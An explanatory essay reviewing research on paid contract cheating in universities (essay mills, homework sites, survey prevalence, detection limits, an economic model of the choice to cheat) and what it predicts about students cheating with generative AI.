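# What the contract cheating industry predicts about cheating with AI

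## What is contract cheating, and how far does AI resemble it?

Contract cheating means getting someone else to do academic work, usually for payment, and submitting it for credit without permission. The work may come from a company that sells essays to order, a freelance programmer, a subscription site that answers homework questions, or a stranger who logs in under the student's name and takes the whole course. Universities punish the student, and a number of countries and American states have also made it an offence to sell such work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students could get much the same work from generative AI, which is software that produces text, code or other content on request. The best-known products are free to try. When ChatGPT came out, researchers had been studying the paid trade for sixteen years, including how many students bought work, how often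 markers noticed, and what happened when governments banned the sellers. The trade is therefore a well-documented precedent for what AI might do to coursework, to the extent that cheating with AI resembles it.

### Where the term came from

The term "contract cheating" dates from a conference paper, Clarke and Lancaster's *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?* (2006). The two British academics had been watching RentACoder, a website where people posted programming jobs and programmers bid for them. They classed 12.3% of the requests as students' coursework. Of the 236 people they identified as contract cheaters, only 8.1% had posted a single request and more than half had posted between two and seven, which Clarke and Lancaster took as a sign of habitual cheating. Agencies also seemed to be using the site, handling students' assignments as subcontractors. The 12.3% figure doesn't show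 how many students cheated, because it is a share of the jobs on one site and covers only requests that two outsiders could recognise as coursework.

Their definition required payment. Later writers dropped that requirement because friends, relatives and classmates also do assignments for students. In *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, Gaumann and Veale (2024) require only forbidden help from a third party, "typically for payment". In *Essay mills and other contract cheating services*, Draper, Lancaster and colleagues (2021) ask whether a student who orders an essay but never hands it in has cheated at all. They also think contract cheating is arguably worse than ordinary plagiarism, because a plagiarist has to know enough about the subject to find and arrange the material, while a buyer only has to know how to send off the assignment brief and pay.

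By that reasoning, an AI-written essay is like a bought one, since pasting a brief into a chatbot also takes no knowledge of the subject. But a chatbot is not obviously a "third party", and many lecturers allow some use of it, so a separate term is safer. AI cheating means using generative AI in assessed work in a way that the assessment's rules forbid.

### Who sold what

The most visible sellers were essay mills, businesses that sell assignments written to order. One firm often ran many of them. Draper and colleagues describe how a search for "nursing essay help" might lead to a page of smiling nurses, and a search for "law essay help" to a page of graduating lawyers, with the same pool of writers working for both. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How Students Cheat in a High-Tech World* (2016) traced one such company, Student Network Resources, which had two employees and had registered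 more than a dozen web domains. Its 150 or so writers typically kept half the price of an order. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Young's *Inside the Booming World Where Students Buy Custom Term Papers* put the usual price at about $10 to $12 a page. The trade has shrunk since then but still exists. Comas-Forgas, Pavlakis and Álvarez-García's *Commercialising academic dishonesty* (2025) found 40 Spanish sites that had bought Google advertising between March 2024 and April 2025. Some offered to write a single chapter, and some promised delivery within 48 hours.

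The writers were mostly freelancers, many of them in Kenya. In the BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat*, one of them, a student called David, said he had written around 360 essays in two years at 250 shillings ($2.28) a page. He worked under someone more senior who held a writer's account on a foreign site. Accounts with good reviews sell for thousands of dollars, so a customer who picked a five-star writer might get someone else. Freelancers also bypassed the platforms. According to EdSurge's *How the ‘Contract Cheating’ Industry Has Gotten More Aggressive in Recruiting Students* (2020), they collected students' email addresses and offered steep discounts to those who balked at the price. Other writers advertised on general job sites such as Upwork, or were classmates who would write a second version for a fee.

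On homework-help sites, of which Chegg is the best known, a subscriber posts a question and reads an answer. Chegg advertised answers in as little as 30 minutes. The Texas Tribune (2020) reported that its honour code prohibits cheating and that the company promises to share user information. Lancaster and Cotarlan showed in *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website* that students used it for contract cheating anyway. Lancaster wrote in BioMed Central's *Cheating during the pandemic?* that requests on the site rose by almost 200% during the pandemic. Many looked like exam questions, with the marks available for each part, though he said there was no guarantee that all of them were cheating.

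In the most extreme form of contract cheating, a student could give a stranger their login and pay them to take the whole course. One seller on Craigslist told The Chronicle of Higher Education that he charged $750 for courses with calculations and $600 for all others, while one website charged nearly $3,000. Two professors at Western Carolina University tested the service by setting up a fake ten-week psychology course and enrolling 15 students, some of whom were told to cheat. One student, enrolled as Joey Sanchez, paid a company $917. The company completed every quiz, exam and discussion post. It refused only to give a live video presentation, and sent slides and a script for that instead. The professors gave Joey an A, even though they were looking for cheating.

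### One order, from search to mark

Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) give the fullest account of a purchase in *Contract cheating in UK higher education*. Posing as a customer, they searched Google for "essay writing services UK" and a similar phrase, then chose five sites from the first page of results. Each site's order form asked for some mix of subject, title, length, level of study, deadline and desired grade. The sites charged more for work that was longer, more advanced, better or needed sooner.

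Each site also had a live chat window, where the researchers posed as "Ryan", a 21-year-old management student who had a 2,000-word essay to write on branding and was worried about Turnitin, the text-matching program his university used. An employee at one company told him that he must rewrite the essay in his own words and that passing it off as his would be unethical. When Ryan asked at another company whether he could just hand the essay in, he was told he could.

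The researchers then placed their orders. In a typical essay mill, Draper and colleagues explain, an administrator checks that the order makes sense and releases it to the writers, who often bid for it. The finished essay goes through a quality check, sometimes with the mill's own plagiarism software, before it reaches the customer, who accepts it or sends it back. Ryan's first supplier charged £250 and delivered the essay two days early, with a signed "quality report" certifying it as upper-second-class work (60 to 69%). A second supplier took £170 for a first-class essay and delivered nothing, and the researchers got the money back through their credit card. They reordered the essay elsewhere for £370.50, and it came nine days early.

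Ten lecturers who taught the subject marked both essays without knowing where they came from. The essay ordered as an upper second averaged 60.3 and the one ordered as a first averaged 59.5, with individual marks ranging from 40 to 85. Two essays are far too few to judge the general quality of bought work, but they show that it could pass ordinary marking and that the grade ordered made little difference to the mark.

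Some sellers threaten or blackmail the students who contact them. An enquiry alone can put a student's contact details in the seller's database, and Draper and colleagues mention threats against students who never bought anything. Hiding one's name may not help, because a blackmailer can run the essay through the text-matching software that universities use, see which university's submission it matches, and look for the student there. Adam Sambrano, a student at Arizona State University, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that he had paid $500 upfront to a man who then stopped replying. When Sambrano tried to recover the money, the man threatened to send the university proof of their arrangement. Sambrano dropped the claim and did the course himself.

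In *Contract cheating and blackmail*, Yorke, Sefcik and Veeran-Colton (2020) put a scenario of this kind to 587 students in Western Australia. Yorke and colleagues (2022) wrote in a summary for the Australian regulator that about 90% had not known of the risk. A small number chose to cheat in the scenario, and half of those changed their minds when they learned about extortion. Researchers quoted in the University of Glasgow's *‘Essay Mills’ Pose Serious Risk to Scottish Universities* confirmed that blackmail had occurred in Scotland but could not say how often.

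### The bought essay and the generated one

| | Essay from an essay mill | Essay from a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $10–12 a page in 2022 (Young); £250 and £370.50 for 2,000 words in the British test (Medway and colleagues) | Nothing on a free account; a monthly subscription for the stronger models |
| Waiting time | Usually days; some sites promise 48 hours (Comas-Forgas and colleagues) | Seconds or minutes |
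| Who else knows | The firm, the writer, sometimes a subcontractor | Usually no person, though the provider may store the conversation |
| Risk of blackmail | Real, of unknown frequency | Very small, since there is no seller with a customer to threaten |
| Matching source text | Usually none | Usually none |
| Fit to the task | Depends on a writer who never attended the course | Depends on what the student supplies; revision is immediate |
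| Partial help | By the chapter, or as proofreading | Any amount, down to one sentence |

Nearly every row favours the student who uses AI. Essay mills could fail to deliver, supply a poor essay or extort their customers. These risks, which were separate from any posed by the university, gave students some reason not to buy, though how much they deterred students is a separate question. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on a laptop, which Gaumann and Veale note is increasingly feasible, need not leave a record with anyone.

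The difference in the row on partial help is easy to underestimate. Essay mills sold parts of essays, but a customer had to decide to buy one. With a chatbot, a student can begin by asking for a spelling check and end up with a new argument, without making a purchase along the way. Gaumann and Veale found it hard to distinguish writing an essay from supporting one, for instance by supplying genuine references.

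The two columns also overlap in practice. In 2023 Gaumann and Veale found a service called EssayAid advertising on TikTok that it would write an essay "in 24 hours with the power of AI". A student who buys from a company like that gets machine-written text but still faces the old risks of contract cheating, because the seller has the student's name on file.

### Why text-matching software misses both

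Turnitin and similar programs look for strings of words that a submission shares with a large store of web pages, publications and earlier student papers. They report a similarity index, which is the percentage of the submission that matches something in the store. This works well against copying but fails against commissioned work because, as *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites* (Lancaster and Clarke, 2007) explained, the work is original and only the name on it is false. The two essays that Medway and colleagues bought scored 24% and 14%, with no single match above 3%. Quotations, reference lists and stock phrases can produce similar scores in an honest essay, and the researchers judged that neither score would have raised suspicion at their own universities.

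Text-matching software tends to miss AI text in the same way that it misses ghost-written work. A language model builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, from statistical patterns it learned in training, so there is normally no source document for the software to find. The store of earlier student papers doesn't help much either, because two students who ask the same question will generally get differently worded answers. A model sometimes reproduces a passage it has memorised, and a hurried ghost-writer sometimes pastes one in. The software can catch those passages, but only because the product has failed to be original.

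### What else the product is for

AI differs from contract cheating here. Essay mills call their essays "model answers", and 33 of the 40 Spanish sites carried a disclaimer about what customers did with the work. Students can learn from a model answer, but probably few customers pay £370.50 just to learn from one written on their own assignment question, at a grade they chose, ahead of their own deadline. One former writer for Student Network Resources told The Chronicle of Higher Education that she had thought she was producing samples for tutors and teachers, and that she quit when she realised she was doing students' work for them.

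People use general-purpose AI models to explain proofs, correct grammar, find bugs and translate letters, and most of their uses have no connection with coursework. Having a ChatGPT account is therefore little evidence of cheating, while a receipt from an essay mill is strong evidence. Whether a given use counts as cheating depends on the rules of the assessment, which can differ between two courses a student takes in the same term.

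The closest predecessors of chatbots are probably services that also had honest customers, such as Chegg and RentACoder. Clarke and Lancaster classed only one in eight RentACoder requests as coursework. Evidence about such services should apply to AI better than evidence about essay mills, but there is much less of it.

### Three measures of detection

Any argument about catching either kind of cheating depends on three quantities. The detection rate is the share of cheated work that a marker or program flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest work that a marker or program flags. The base rate is the share of all submitted work that is cheated.

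People tend to forget that the reliability of a flag depends on the base rate, which is the share of essays that involve cheating. A hypothetical program might flag 80% of cheated essays and 2% of honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 essays are cheated, it flags 40 cheats and 19 honest students, so about one accusation in three is false. If 300 are cheated, it flags 240 cheats and 14 honest students, so about one accusation in eighteen is false.

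## How many students paid for work, and how good are the surveys?

The base rates in that example, 5% and 30%, are made up. The real rate of contract cheating is hard to measure because a bought essay looks much like any other and sellers don't publish their customer lists. Researchers have mostly asked students whether they ever paid for work, and those who have paid have good reason to deny it.

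### Forty years of surveys

Newton (2018), in *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education*, gathered every English-language survey he could find that asked students whether they had paid someone to do an assignment. The surveys covered 54,514 students in 71 samples from 65 studies, dated from 1978 to 2016. Of these students, 1,919 (3.52%) said they had paid. The median sample also had a rate of 3.5%, although two large surveys with lower rates supplied nearly two-fifths of all the answers. The rate was 1.0% among 13,644 students in Canada in 2002 and 0.3% among 7,421 in the United States in 2005.

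Newton's other figure, which got more attention, was the 15.7% share of students admitting to contract cheating in samples from 2014 onwards. He scaled this up to a possible 31 million students worldwide. "The numbers are clearly going up," he said in Times Higher Education's *Study* (2018). The correlation between a survey's year and the share admitting to contract cheating was 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is unlikely to be due to chance, but in a straight-line model the year explained only about 14% of the variation between samples.

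Fifty of Newton's 71 samples were convenience samples, meaning that the researchers surveyed whoever was within reach and willing, and only seven claimed any random selection. For 38 samples, he found no sign that the researchers had made clear to students that their answers were anonymous. Where he could work out response rates, the overall rate was 5.86%, or 42,108 answers from 718,526 students. An earlier review of misconduct among scientists had excluded every survey without random sampling, and Newton wrote that the same rule would have excluded almost all the research he had. He saw little value in more convenience surveys, even large ones.

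### Where the rise came from

The 15.7% figure comes from only twelve samples, with 2,369 students in total. Newton lists the samples in an appendix.

| Country | Students | Said yes | What the researchers asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 120 | 45.8% | Paying another person to complete or write an assignment |
| Georgia (the country) | 83 | 38.4% | Trying to buy a full paper to submit as a term project |
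| Ethiopia | 352 | 26.7% | Buying a paper from a term-paper mill and submitting it |
| Germany | 72 | 22.3% | Paying others to do homework |
| Turkey | 106 | 22.0% | Paying others to do homework |
| Saudi Arabia | 148 | 21.6% | Renting or buying a finished assignment online |
| Iran | 132 | 21.2% | Paying others to do homework |
| Turkey | 386 | 18.9% | Ever paying someone to do an assignment |
| Philippines | 30 | 6.0% | Buying from a paper mill, or paying someone to write (averaged) |
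| Australia | 147 | 3.4% | Doing what a student in a story did, who buys an essay from a website |
| Philippines | 237 | 3.0% | Presenting a purchased paper as one's own |
| United States | 556 | 0.9% | Selling, buying or otherwise distributing exams, essays or notes |

About ten of the 703 students in the American and Australian samples combined, or 1.4%, said they had paid for work. Those two surveys alone would not be evidence of a widespread problem.

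The surveys changed in 2014 mainly in where they came from. The United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand supplied 53 of the 59 earlier samples but only two of the twelve later ones. I pooled Newton's samples separately for those five countries and for everywhere else. In the five countries, the share was 2.3% before 2014 and 1.4% afterwards. Everywhere else, it rose from 15.7%, which happens to match the headline figure for all the later samples, to 21.7%. That rise might be real, but the earlier samples come from Singapore, South Korea, Nigeria, Taiwan and Iran, and only Iran appears again later. The Singapore survey had already found 21.4% in 2001.

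The questions also varied. Buying a term paper from a company is much narrower than paying someone to do homework, which could include giving a roommate a little money for a problem set. Nineteen of the 71 samples used wording such as "purchased or obtained", so a student who got an essay for free could also say yes. Newton compared these with the samples that required payment and found no significant difference, which is some reassurance that this wording didn't distort the results. He couldn't make the same comparison for the time period, because some surveys asked about the past year and others about a student's whole time at university.

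Newton tested his trend by splitting the samples into two halves, taking alternate ones in order of date, and found a rise in both.

This doesn't settle much, because both halves contain the same shift from American campuses to Turkish and Ghanaian ones. The test protects against a few unusual samples but not against a bias shared by all of them.

He also found that samples in which many students admitted to the most common kind of misconduct, whatever it was, tended to have many who admitted to paying for work (a correlation of 0.59). Students in those samples may have cheated more in every way, or they may have been more willing to admit it.

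Newton raised the geographical problem himself. He answered that if the upward trend appears only because nobody surveyed the right countries in the 1980s, then the true worldwide rate was higher all along, which is arguably worse. That is a fair reason to worry about how many students pay for work, but it doesn't show that the share has grown. It also doesn't make 15.7% a world average, since a single survey of 120 students in Ghana supplied about one in seven of the yes answers behind that figure.

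*Contract Cheating Hits 15%*, a post on a website about the subject, assumed that contract cheating was rising by about five percentage points a decade and projected that it would reach 20% of students by 2028 and 25% by 2038, "if nothing changes". ChatGPT gave students a free substitute in November 2022, so the forecast can never be tested cleanly. It was already weak, because its starting level came mostly from one group of countries and it assumed that students everywhere followed the same trend. Curtis, whose Australian survey is discussed below, said in an interview, Universitas' *Guy Curtis*, that three long-running studies showed plagiarism and cheating in general falling between 1990 and 2019. Those studies covered many kinds of cheating, and copying and pasting fell the most, so they can't rule out a rise in bought work, but they do make a general surge in cheating less plausible.

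### One country, several answers

Australia has better data than most places. For *Contract cheating*, Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2019) surveyed 14,086 students at eight universities there about behaviour ranging from trading notes to paying someone to sit an exam. In a summary for the study-help company Studiosity, the researchers reported that 27% of students had shared a completed assignment with another student and 15% had bought, sold or traded notes. Only 6% had done anything the researchers classed as cheating, mostly with friends, family and other students rather than companies.

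Narrower definitions of cheating give even lower figures. About 2.2% of students had obtained an assignment in order to submit it, and roughly two-thirds of those did submit it. Money had changed hands for 13.3% of the cheating group, or about 0.8% of everyone surveyed. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report 27%, 6%, 2% or 1% from the same survey, depending on how it defined cheating. Only the 1% figure is close to what Newton was counting.

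It seems safe to say that many students who bought work did so more than once, but not that most did it habitually. Curtis and Clare's *How Prevalent is Contract Cheating* (2017) pooled five existing datasets covering 1,378 students and found that 3.5% had ever engaged in contract cheating, with a range from 0.3% to 7.9% between samples. Of those who had, 62.5% had done it more than once, which fits the habitual customers whom Clarke and Lancaster saw on RentACoder. But that is only 30 of 48 students, and more than half of the 48 came from one Iranian sample. Without that sample, the overall share who had cheated falls to 2.1%. In the much larger survey by Bretag and colleagues, about four-fifths of the students who had obtained an assignment to submit had done so once or twice, and one-fifth had done so three times or more.

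### Paying for the truth

All of these figures depend on students admitting that they cheated. Guy Curtis, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his colleagues tried to find out how many cheated without admitting it. Curtis's *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating* describes the study, which had 4,098 respondents from six universities and six independent colleges.

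Each student first chose a charity, and the researchers gave it money for every completed survey. They told half the students that the charity would get more if their answers were more truthful, and gave them a link explaining how the scoring worked. The other half answered without this incentive.

The researchers couldn't check whether answers were true, so they scored them with the Bayesian truth serum, a technique developed by the economist Drazen Prelec. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. One component of the score is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. If the group expects 2% to say yes and 2.5% do, a yes scores log(2.5/2), or about 0.22, while a no scores slightly below zero. A second component rewards accurate predictions. The scoring should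 favor honesty because people tend to overestimate how many others are like them. A student who has bought an essay will probably think buying is more common than the rest of the group does, and should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. If so, the honest answer has the best expected score.

The incentive was only the first step. The students also estimated what share of other students had bought work, and what share of those buyers would admit it. This gives three routes to the true figure:

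1. Take the admissions at face value.
2. Take the students' estimate of how many others cheat.
3. Divide the admissions by the share of cheats who, in the students' opinion, would admit it.

In an invented example, 2.5% of students admit to buying work, students think 10% of others do it, and they think one buyer in five would admit it. The three estimates of how many students buy work are then 2.5%, 10% and 12.5% (2.5% divided by one fifth). Curtis and his colleagues combined such estimates by taking their geometric mean, as psychologists had earlier done to study misconduct among researchers. Here the geometric mean is the cube root of 2.5 × 10 × 12.5, or about 6.8%.

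With the incentive, 2.46 times as many students actually admitted to submitting ghost-written work as in the group without it. After combining the three figures, the researchers estimated that 7.9% of students had bought and submitted such work, about four times the figure of around 2% from earlier Australian surveys. For assignments downloaded from a collection of pre-written work, the estimate was 11.4%. Curtis summarised the results as "8 to 11 per cent", which is easy to misread as a margin of error, but the two numbers are estimates for different kinds of cheating. They can't be added together either, since some students presumably did both.

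### How much to trust the correction

The incentive accounts for only part of the gap between 2% and 7.9%, since multiplying an admission rate of 1% or 2% by 2.46 gives about 2.5% to 5%. The rest comes from what students believe about each other, and they may be badly wrong. If everyone on a campus has heard the same story about one essay mill, students could give high estimates even if few of them buy essays.

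It is also uncertain whether the truth serum works. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) tested it on 877 people in a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect any data. Participants rated ten statements that most people would hesitate to endorse in public, such as that some groups are simply inferior to others. People promised a bonus for honesty should have agreed more if the serum worked, but they agreed less, scoring about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, against 25 for those without the bonus. Paying part of the bonus midway, to show that the money was real, made no difference. An earlier registered report also did not find the expected benefit.

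This is a serious problem for the method, though perhaps less so for the Australian result. Neville and Williams asked about opinions, and they concede that they may have misjudged which answers their participants found embarrassing. Whether someone has ever bought an essay is a matter of fact, and it is fairly clear which answer is the embarrassing one. The Australian pattern also makes sense. According to Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* (2021), the incentive barely changed admissions of file-sharing, which students seemed to find more acceptable, but it did change admissions of buying work. Curtis cites an American study in which three times as many researchers admitted to falsifying data when they had an incentive to be honest. Shame would produce exactly this difference. (It also suggests that surveys of AI use may be more candid where students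 don't think they are doing anything wrong.)

So the evidence that plain surveys miss some buyers is decent, and the evidence that they miss three out of four is much weaker.

### A range, and which way it probably errs

A reasonable range for the share of students in Australia who had ever paid for work and submitted it is about 1% to 8%, with plain admissions near the bottom and the corrected estimate at the top. The other English-speaking countries in Newton's review look broadly similar. All but two of the 55 samples from the five countries gave 9% or less. One of the exceptions was a British survey of 176 students that found 29.5%. Outside those countries, survey results range from 3% to 46%, and most of the surveys are too small and too local to be much use for estimating the rate in a whole country.

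Sales figures don't narrow down how many students paid for work. Newton quotes a 2014 estimate that the essay industry took in more than $100 million a year, while Universitas quotes an American education writer who called it a billion-dollar market. Neither figure would include payments to classmates.

Even the top of the range implies a low base rate of bought work, because the surveys count students rather than assignments. If 8% of students each bought two of the thirty assignments in their degree, only about 0.5% of submitted work would be bought. About five in six accusations made by the hypothetical program from the previous section would then be wrong.

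The true share of students who paid for work is probably higher than plain surveys suggest, though some errors push the estimate up. When few students have paid, careless answers can inflate the total. If two respondents in a hundred tick yes or no at random, they add about one percentage point, which is a lot when the total is 2% or 3%. Other problems can make the estimate too low. Newton points out that people who volunteer for surveys tend to be older, female and well educated, while the students most likely to cheat tend to be young men with poor grades. Students who have bought work also have more to fear from a leak. In the samples whose response rate Newton could establish, about 94% of the students researchers approached did not answer.

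## Why did students pay for work, and what changes when the price falls to almost nothing?

However you read those surveys, most students never paid for work, although they needed only a search engine and a bank card to do so. The effect of free AI depends largely on why they didn't. If the price deterred them, free AI removes the main obstacle, but if they thought buying work was wrong, a lower price may change little, because a free essay is as dishonest as one that costs £250.

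### What went with cheating

Bretag and colleagues compared the 814 students in their Australian survey who admitted to some form of cheating with the other respondents. The cheating group was less happy with the teaching. In that group, 54.9% agreed that lecturers made sure they understood what an assignment required, compared with 70.2% of the others, and 44% thought they got enough feedback to learn from, compared with 56.3%. They were also more likely to agree that their subjects offered "lots of opportunities to cheat" (42.2% compared with 28.5%).

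The researchers then used a statistical model to separate these influences from age, gender, subject and other characteristics. Each step up their scale of dissatisfaction was still associated with about 63% higher odds of obtaining an assignment to submit. That doesn't show that poor teaching causes cheating, since a student who has cheated has a reason to think badly of the course. The link with perceived opportunity doesn't establish a cause either because, as Bretag and colleagues point out, students who mean to cheat may notice openings that others miss.

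The evidence on language is mixed. Students who spoke a language other than English at home made up 21.2% of the respondents but 40.2% of the cheating group. In the model, however, home language had a clear effect only on getting help in an exam and sending someone else to sit one, not on obtaining assignments. Different values don't seem to explain much either, because 89.6% of the international students in the cheating group agreed that obtaining an assignment to submit was wrong, compared with 92.8% of domestic students. If studying in a second language leads some students to buy essays, a more likely reason is that their own essays take longer to write and earn lower marks.

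### An experiment with the price

Rigby, Burton and colleagues (2015), in *Contract cheating & the market in essays*, tested how the terms of a purchase affected students' choices. They asked 90 students at three British universities, all with an essay due in two or three weeks, to imagine buying that essay. Each student made eight choices, each time from three essays that differed in price (£25 to £100), grade, risk of getting caught (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100) and penalty (a zero for the course unit, or repeating the year). The student could also buy nothing and take the grade they expected for their own work.

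Half the students chose to buy at least once. The researchers had expected fewer to do so because academics were running the session. Only seven students bought all eight times, so most of the buyers were weighing the terms. Fifteen of the 18 students who spoke English as an additional language bought at least once, compared with 30 of the other 72. A second experiment used gambles for real cash to measure how cautious each student was, and the less cautious students were more willing to buy.

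The choices fitted a model with two groups of students. In the willing group, a student who expected a first would pay £93 for a first-class essay at the lowest risk and penalty. That student would gain no marks, so the £93 is only for avoiding the work. A student who expected a third would pay up to £277 for a first, but this is an extrapolation because no essay in the experiment cost more than £100. When the risk was 1 in 100 and the penalty was repeating the year, the price students would pay was not reliably above zero for any essay in the model.

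Price hardly mattered to the reluctant group. The model's coefficients imply that students in this group who expected a third would, on average, be worse off accepting a first-class essay, even if it were free, under three of the four combinations of risk and penalty. Under the fourth, the essay would be worth about £7 to them.

The purchases were hypothetical, and the sample was small. Students may have agreed to buy too readily because nothing was at stake, or refused because a lecturer was in the room. The experiment also guaranteed the grade, which no essay mill could do. Rigby and colleagues couldn't tell whether the students who always refused were averse to dishonesty or had not seen a good enough offer.

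### Why most students say they didn't buy

Rundle, Curtis and Clare (2019), in *Why Students Do Not Engage in Contract Cheating*, put that question to 1,204 students who said they had never paid for work. The students rated 21 possible reasons from 1 (not a reason at all) to 5 (the main reason). Some of the average scores were:

| Reason for not buying | Average score |
|---|---|
| It is wrong or immoral | 4.20 |
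| Wanting the sense of achievement | 3.86 |
| Shame, guilt or remorse | 3.77 |
| Fear of getting caught | 3.05 |
| Not trusting others to do the work well | 2.93 |
| Not knowing where to find a writer | 2.09 |
| Not being able to afford it | 2.00 |

*University students’ understanding of contract cheating* reports similar results from focus groups in Kuwait. Participants named moral and religious values as major reasons why some students don't cheat, and fear of getting caught and the waste of money as minor ones.

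If these answers are right, price was one of the weakest restraints. But people like to attribute their good behaviour to principle, and a student who rules out buying on principle never considers the price. The sample was also 87.5% women and leaned towards psychology students.

The averages also hide a minority who rated affordability much higher. Answers about affordability averaged 2.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.32, which is possible only if at least 9% of the students gave it a 4 or a 5. Only about 2% of those who started the survey admitted to ever having paid for work. If price held back even 9% of students, that group would be several times larger than the group who admitted to paying, so a free substitute could multiply the number of cheats while most students stayed as honest as before.

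### Opportunity as well as motive

Rundle and colleagues took their questions partly from criminology, where several theories give opportunity as much weight as motive. According to routine activity theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target without a capable guardian present. In coursework, the offender is a student who doesn't want to write an essay, the target is an essay written at home, and nobody is there to watch. According to the rational choice perspective, people also weigh risk, reward and effort as they see them at the time. On both views, cheating can rise when it becomes easier or less risky, even if students' character stays the same.

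Lack of opportunity was the weakest group of reasons for not buying work in the survey, averaging 1.58, which may seem to count against these theories. Most students evidently thought they could find a writer if they wanted one. But students with less self-control gave lack of opportunity somewhat more weight, and they are the ones we would expect to give in when the opportunity arises. The correlation between self-control and this reason was modest (−0.23).

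The opportunity to cheat often depended on knowing someone who would help. When the Australian students who had obtained an assignment told Bretag and colleagues where it came from, only 7% of the answers named a professional service, and most named other students, friends or family. Students on fully online courses were 9.3% of the respondents but only 4.3% of the cheating group, perhaps because they had fewer classmates to ask. Students who have no classmate to ask can now use AI instead.

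### The decision as an inequality

Economists have modelled crime as a weighing of gains against expected punishment since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, and the same approach fits the decision to cheat. A student cheats when

G + T > P + qF + M

G is the value of the better grade, and T is the value of the time saved. P is the price, including the trouble of finding a seller and the chance of losing the money. q is the student's estimate of the risk of getting caught, and F is how bad that would be, so qF is the expected penalty. M is moral discomfort, measured as the amount of money that would just make up for it.

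Suppose a student has a 2,000-word essay to write (all the values here are invented). A better grade is worth £60 to her and the ten hours she would save are worth £100, so she would gain £160 by cheating. An essay mill charges £250. She puts the risk of getting caught at 1% and the harm at £5,000, an expected penalty of £50, and her moral discomfort is equivalent to £80. The fee, expected penalty and discomfort total £380, so she writes the essay herself. A student who is about to fail the course might value the better grade at £400, and he would buy.

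Now she can use AI, and the price falls to zero. If nothing else changes, her costs are £130 and her gain is £160, so she cheats, although she is as honest as before. The next table extends the example to a short weekly task and to a student who uses AI only for an outline and some rewriting, in a course that forbids both uses.

| Invented values, in pounds | G + T | P | qF | M | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
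| Essay from an essay mill | 160 | 250 | 50 | 80 | −220 |
| Whole essay from AI | 160 | 0 | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Outline and rewriting from AI | 100 | 0 | 10 | 15 | +75 |
| Short task from a paid writer | 25 | 30 | 5 | 10 | −20 |
| Short task from AI | 25 | 0 | 5 | 10 | +10 |

The result depends heavily on moral discomfort. If her discomfort were £120 instead of £80, a whole essay from AI would leave her £10 worse off, and she would still write her own. In this example, the lower price would lead students to cheat only if their discomfort is below £110. How much AI increases cheating therefore depends on how many students are below that threshold, which can't be worked out from invented numbers.

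A frightening penalty seems to deter students more than its tiny probability would justify, though the estimates are imprecise. The published coefficients from an experiment by Rigby and colleagues imply that, at a risk of 1 in 1,000, changing the penalty from a zero in one unit to repeating the year cut what a student willing to buy work would pay by about £84. If students simply multiplied the harm of a penalty by its probability, repeating the year would have to be £84,000 worse than the zero. At a risk of 1 in 100, the same calculation gives about £17,500.

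### Three predictions

**AI takes standard work from paid writers.** Students who already buy essays have got over their moral discomfort and accepted the risk. To keep them as customers, a writer has to produce something worth £250 more to them than the AI version, or offer a much lower risk of getting caught. That is hard to do for an ordinary undergraduate essay or a routine programming exercise. AI also removes the fear of paying for an essay that turns out to be poor or copied, which Rigby and colleagues thought might keep some willing students out of the real market. Paid sellers should hold on longest to work that needs a person, such as sitting an exam under someone else's name. The prediction that AI will take standard work concerns only students who were already paying, so it doesn't depend on why others refrained.

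**Cheating spreads to new students and to small tasks.** Even for a small task, a student who bought work had to find a seller, explain the assignment, pay, and wait. *Turnaround time and market capacity in contract cheating* found that students requested an average turnaround of five days. Few students would go through that for a discussion post worth 1% of the mark and due tomorrow, but AI can write one in seconds. The new cheats should include students who were put off by the price, students who didn't know anyone to ask, and students who never wanted to avoid an essay badly enough to arrange a purchase.

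**Partial use becomes the common form.** In the example, the student gains more from an outline and some rewriting than from a whole essay, because using less help reduces her discomfort and risk more than it reduces the benefit. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Rigby and colleagues cite experiments on lying in which some people never lied, some lied whenever it paid, and others lied only as much as they could while still thinking well of themselves. A bought essay leaves little room for such a compromise. Newton argues that payment makes the act deliberate and planned. A student who accepts a chatbot's new opening paragraph hasn't planned anything and can still feel that the essay is hers.

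Unclear rules make it easier to cheat with AI. Times Higher Education's *Universities need to ‘redefine cheating’ in age of AI* (2025) reported on a study that concluded AI had "blurred the line" between academic support and misconduct. Universities also haven't agreed on what to call the offence. *Collusion, plagiarism, or contract cheating?* (2025) explains that most procedures use the type of misconduct to decide how serious it is and what penalty applies. A student who can't tell how her use of AI would be classified can't know what penalty she is risking, and may well assume it is light.

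### Was it ever the price?

The second prediction assumes that price and trouble held many students back. The best reason to doubt this is that students could cheat for free long before AI. Most of the Australian students who obtained an assignment to submit paid nothing for it, yet very few students obtained one. If price had been the main barrier, more students should have asked a friend. The reluctant group in the British experiment, who saw little or no value in even a free essay, also fits this account, as do the high scores for morality among students who had never paid. If this account is right, AI would mostly replace paid writers and lead few more students to cheat.

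But even unpaid help from a friend had drawbacks. The student had to know someone willing and able, admit to wanting to cheat, and owe a favour afterwards. A classmate's old essay could also set off the text-matching software. AI removes nearly all these drawbacks, so the small number of students who cheated with free help is weaker evidence about cheating with AI than it first appears.

Believing that cheating is wrong also doesn't reliably prevent it. In the Australian cheating group, 91.7% agreed that obtaining an assignment to submit was wrong, compared with 98% of the other students. Belief does make a difference, since those percentages imply that about one in five of the students who didn't call it wrong belonged to the cheating group, compared with about one in eighteen of those who did.

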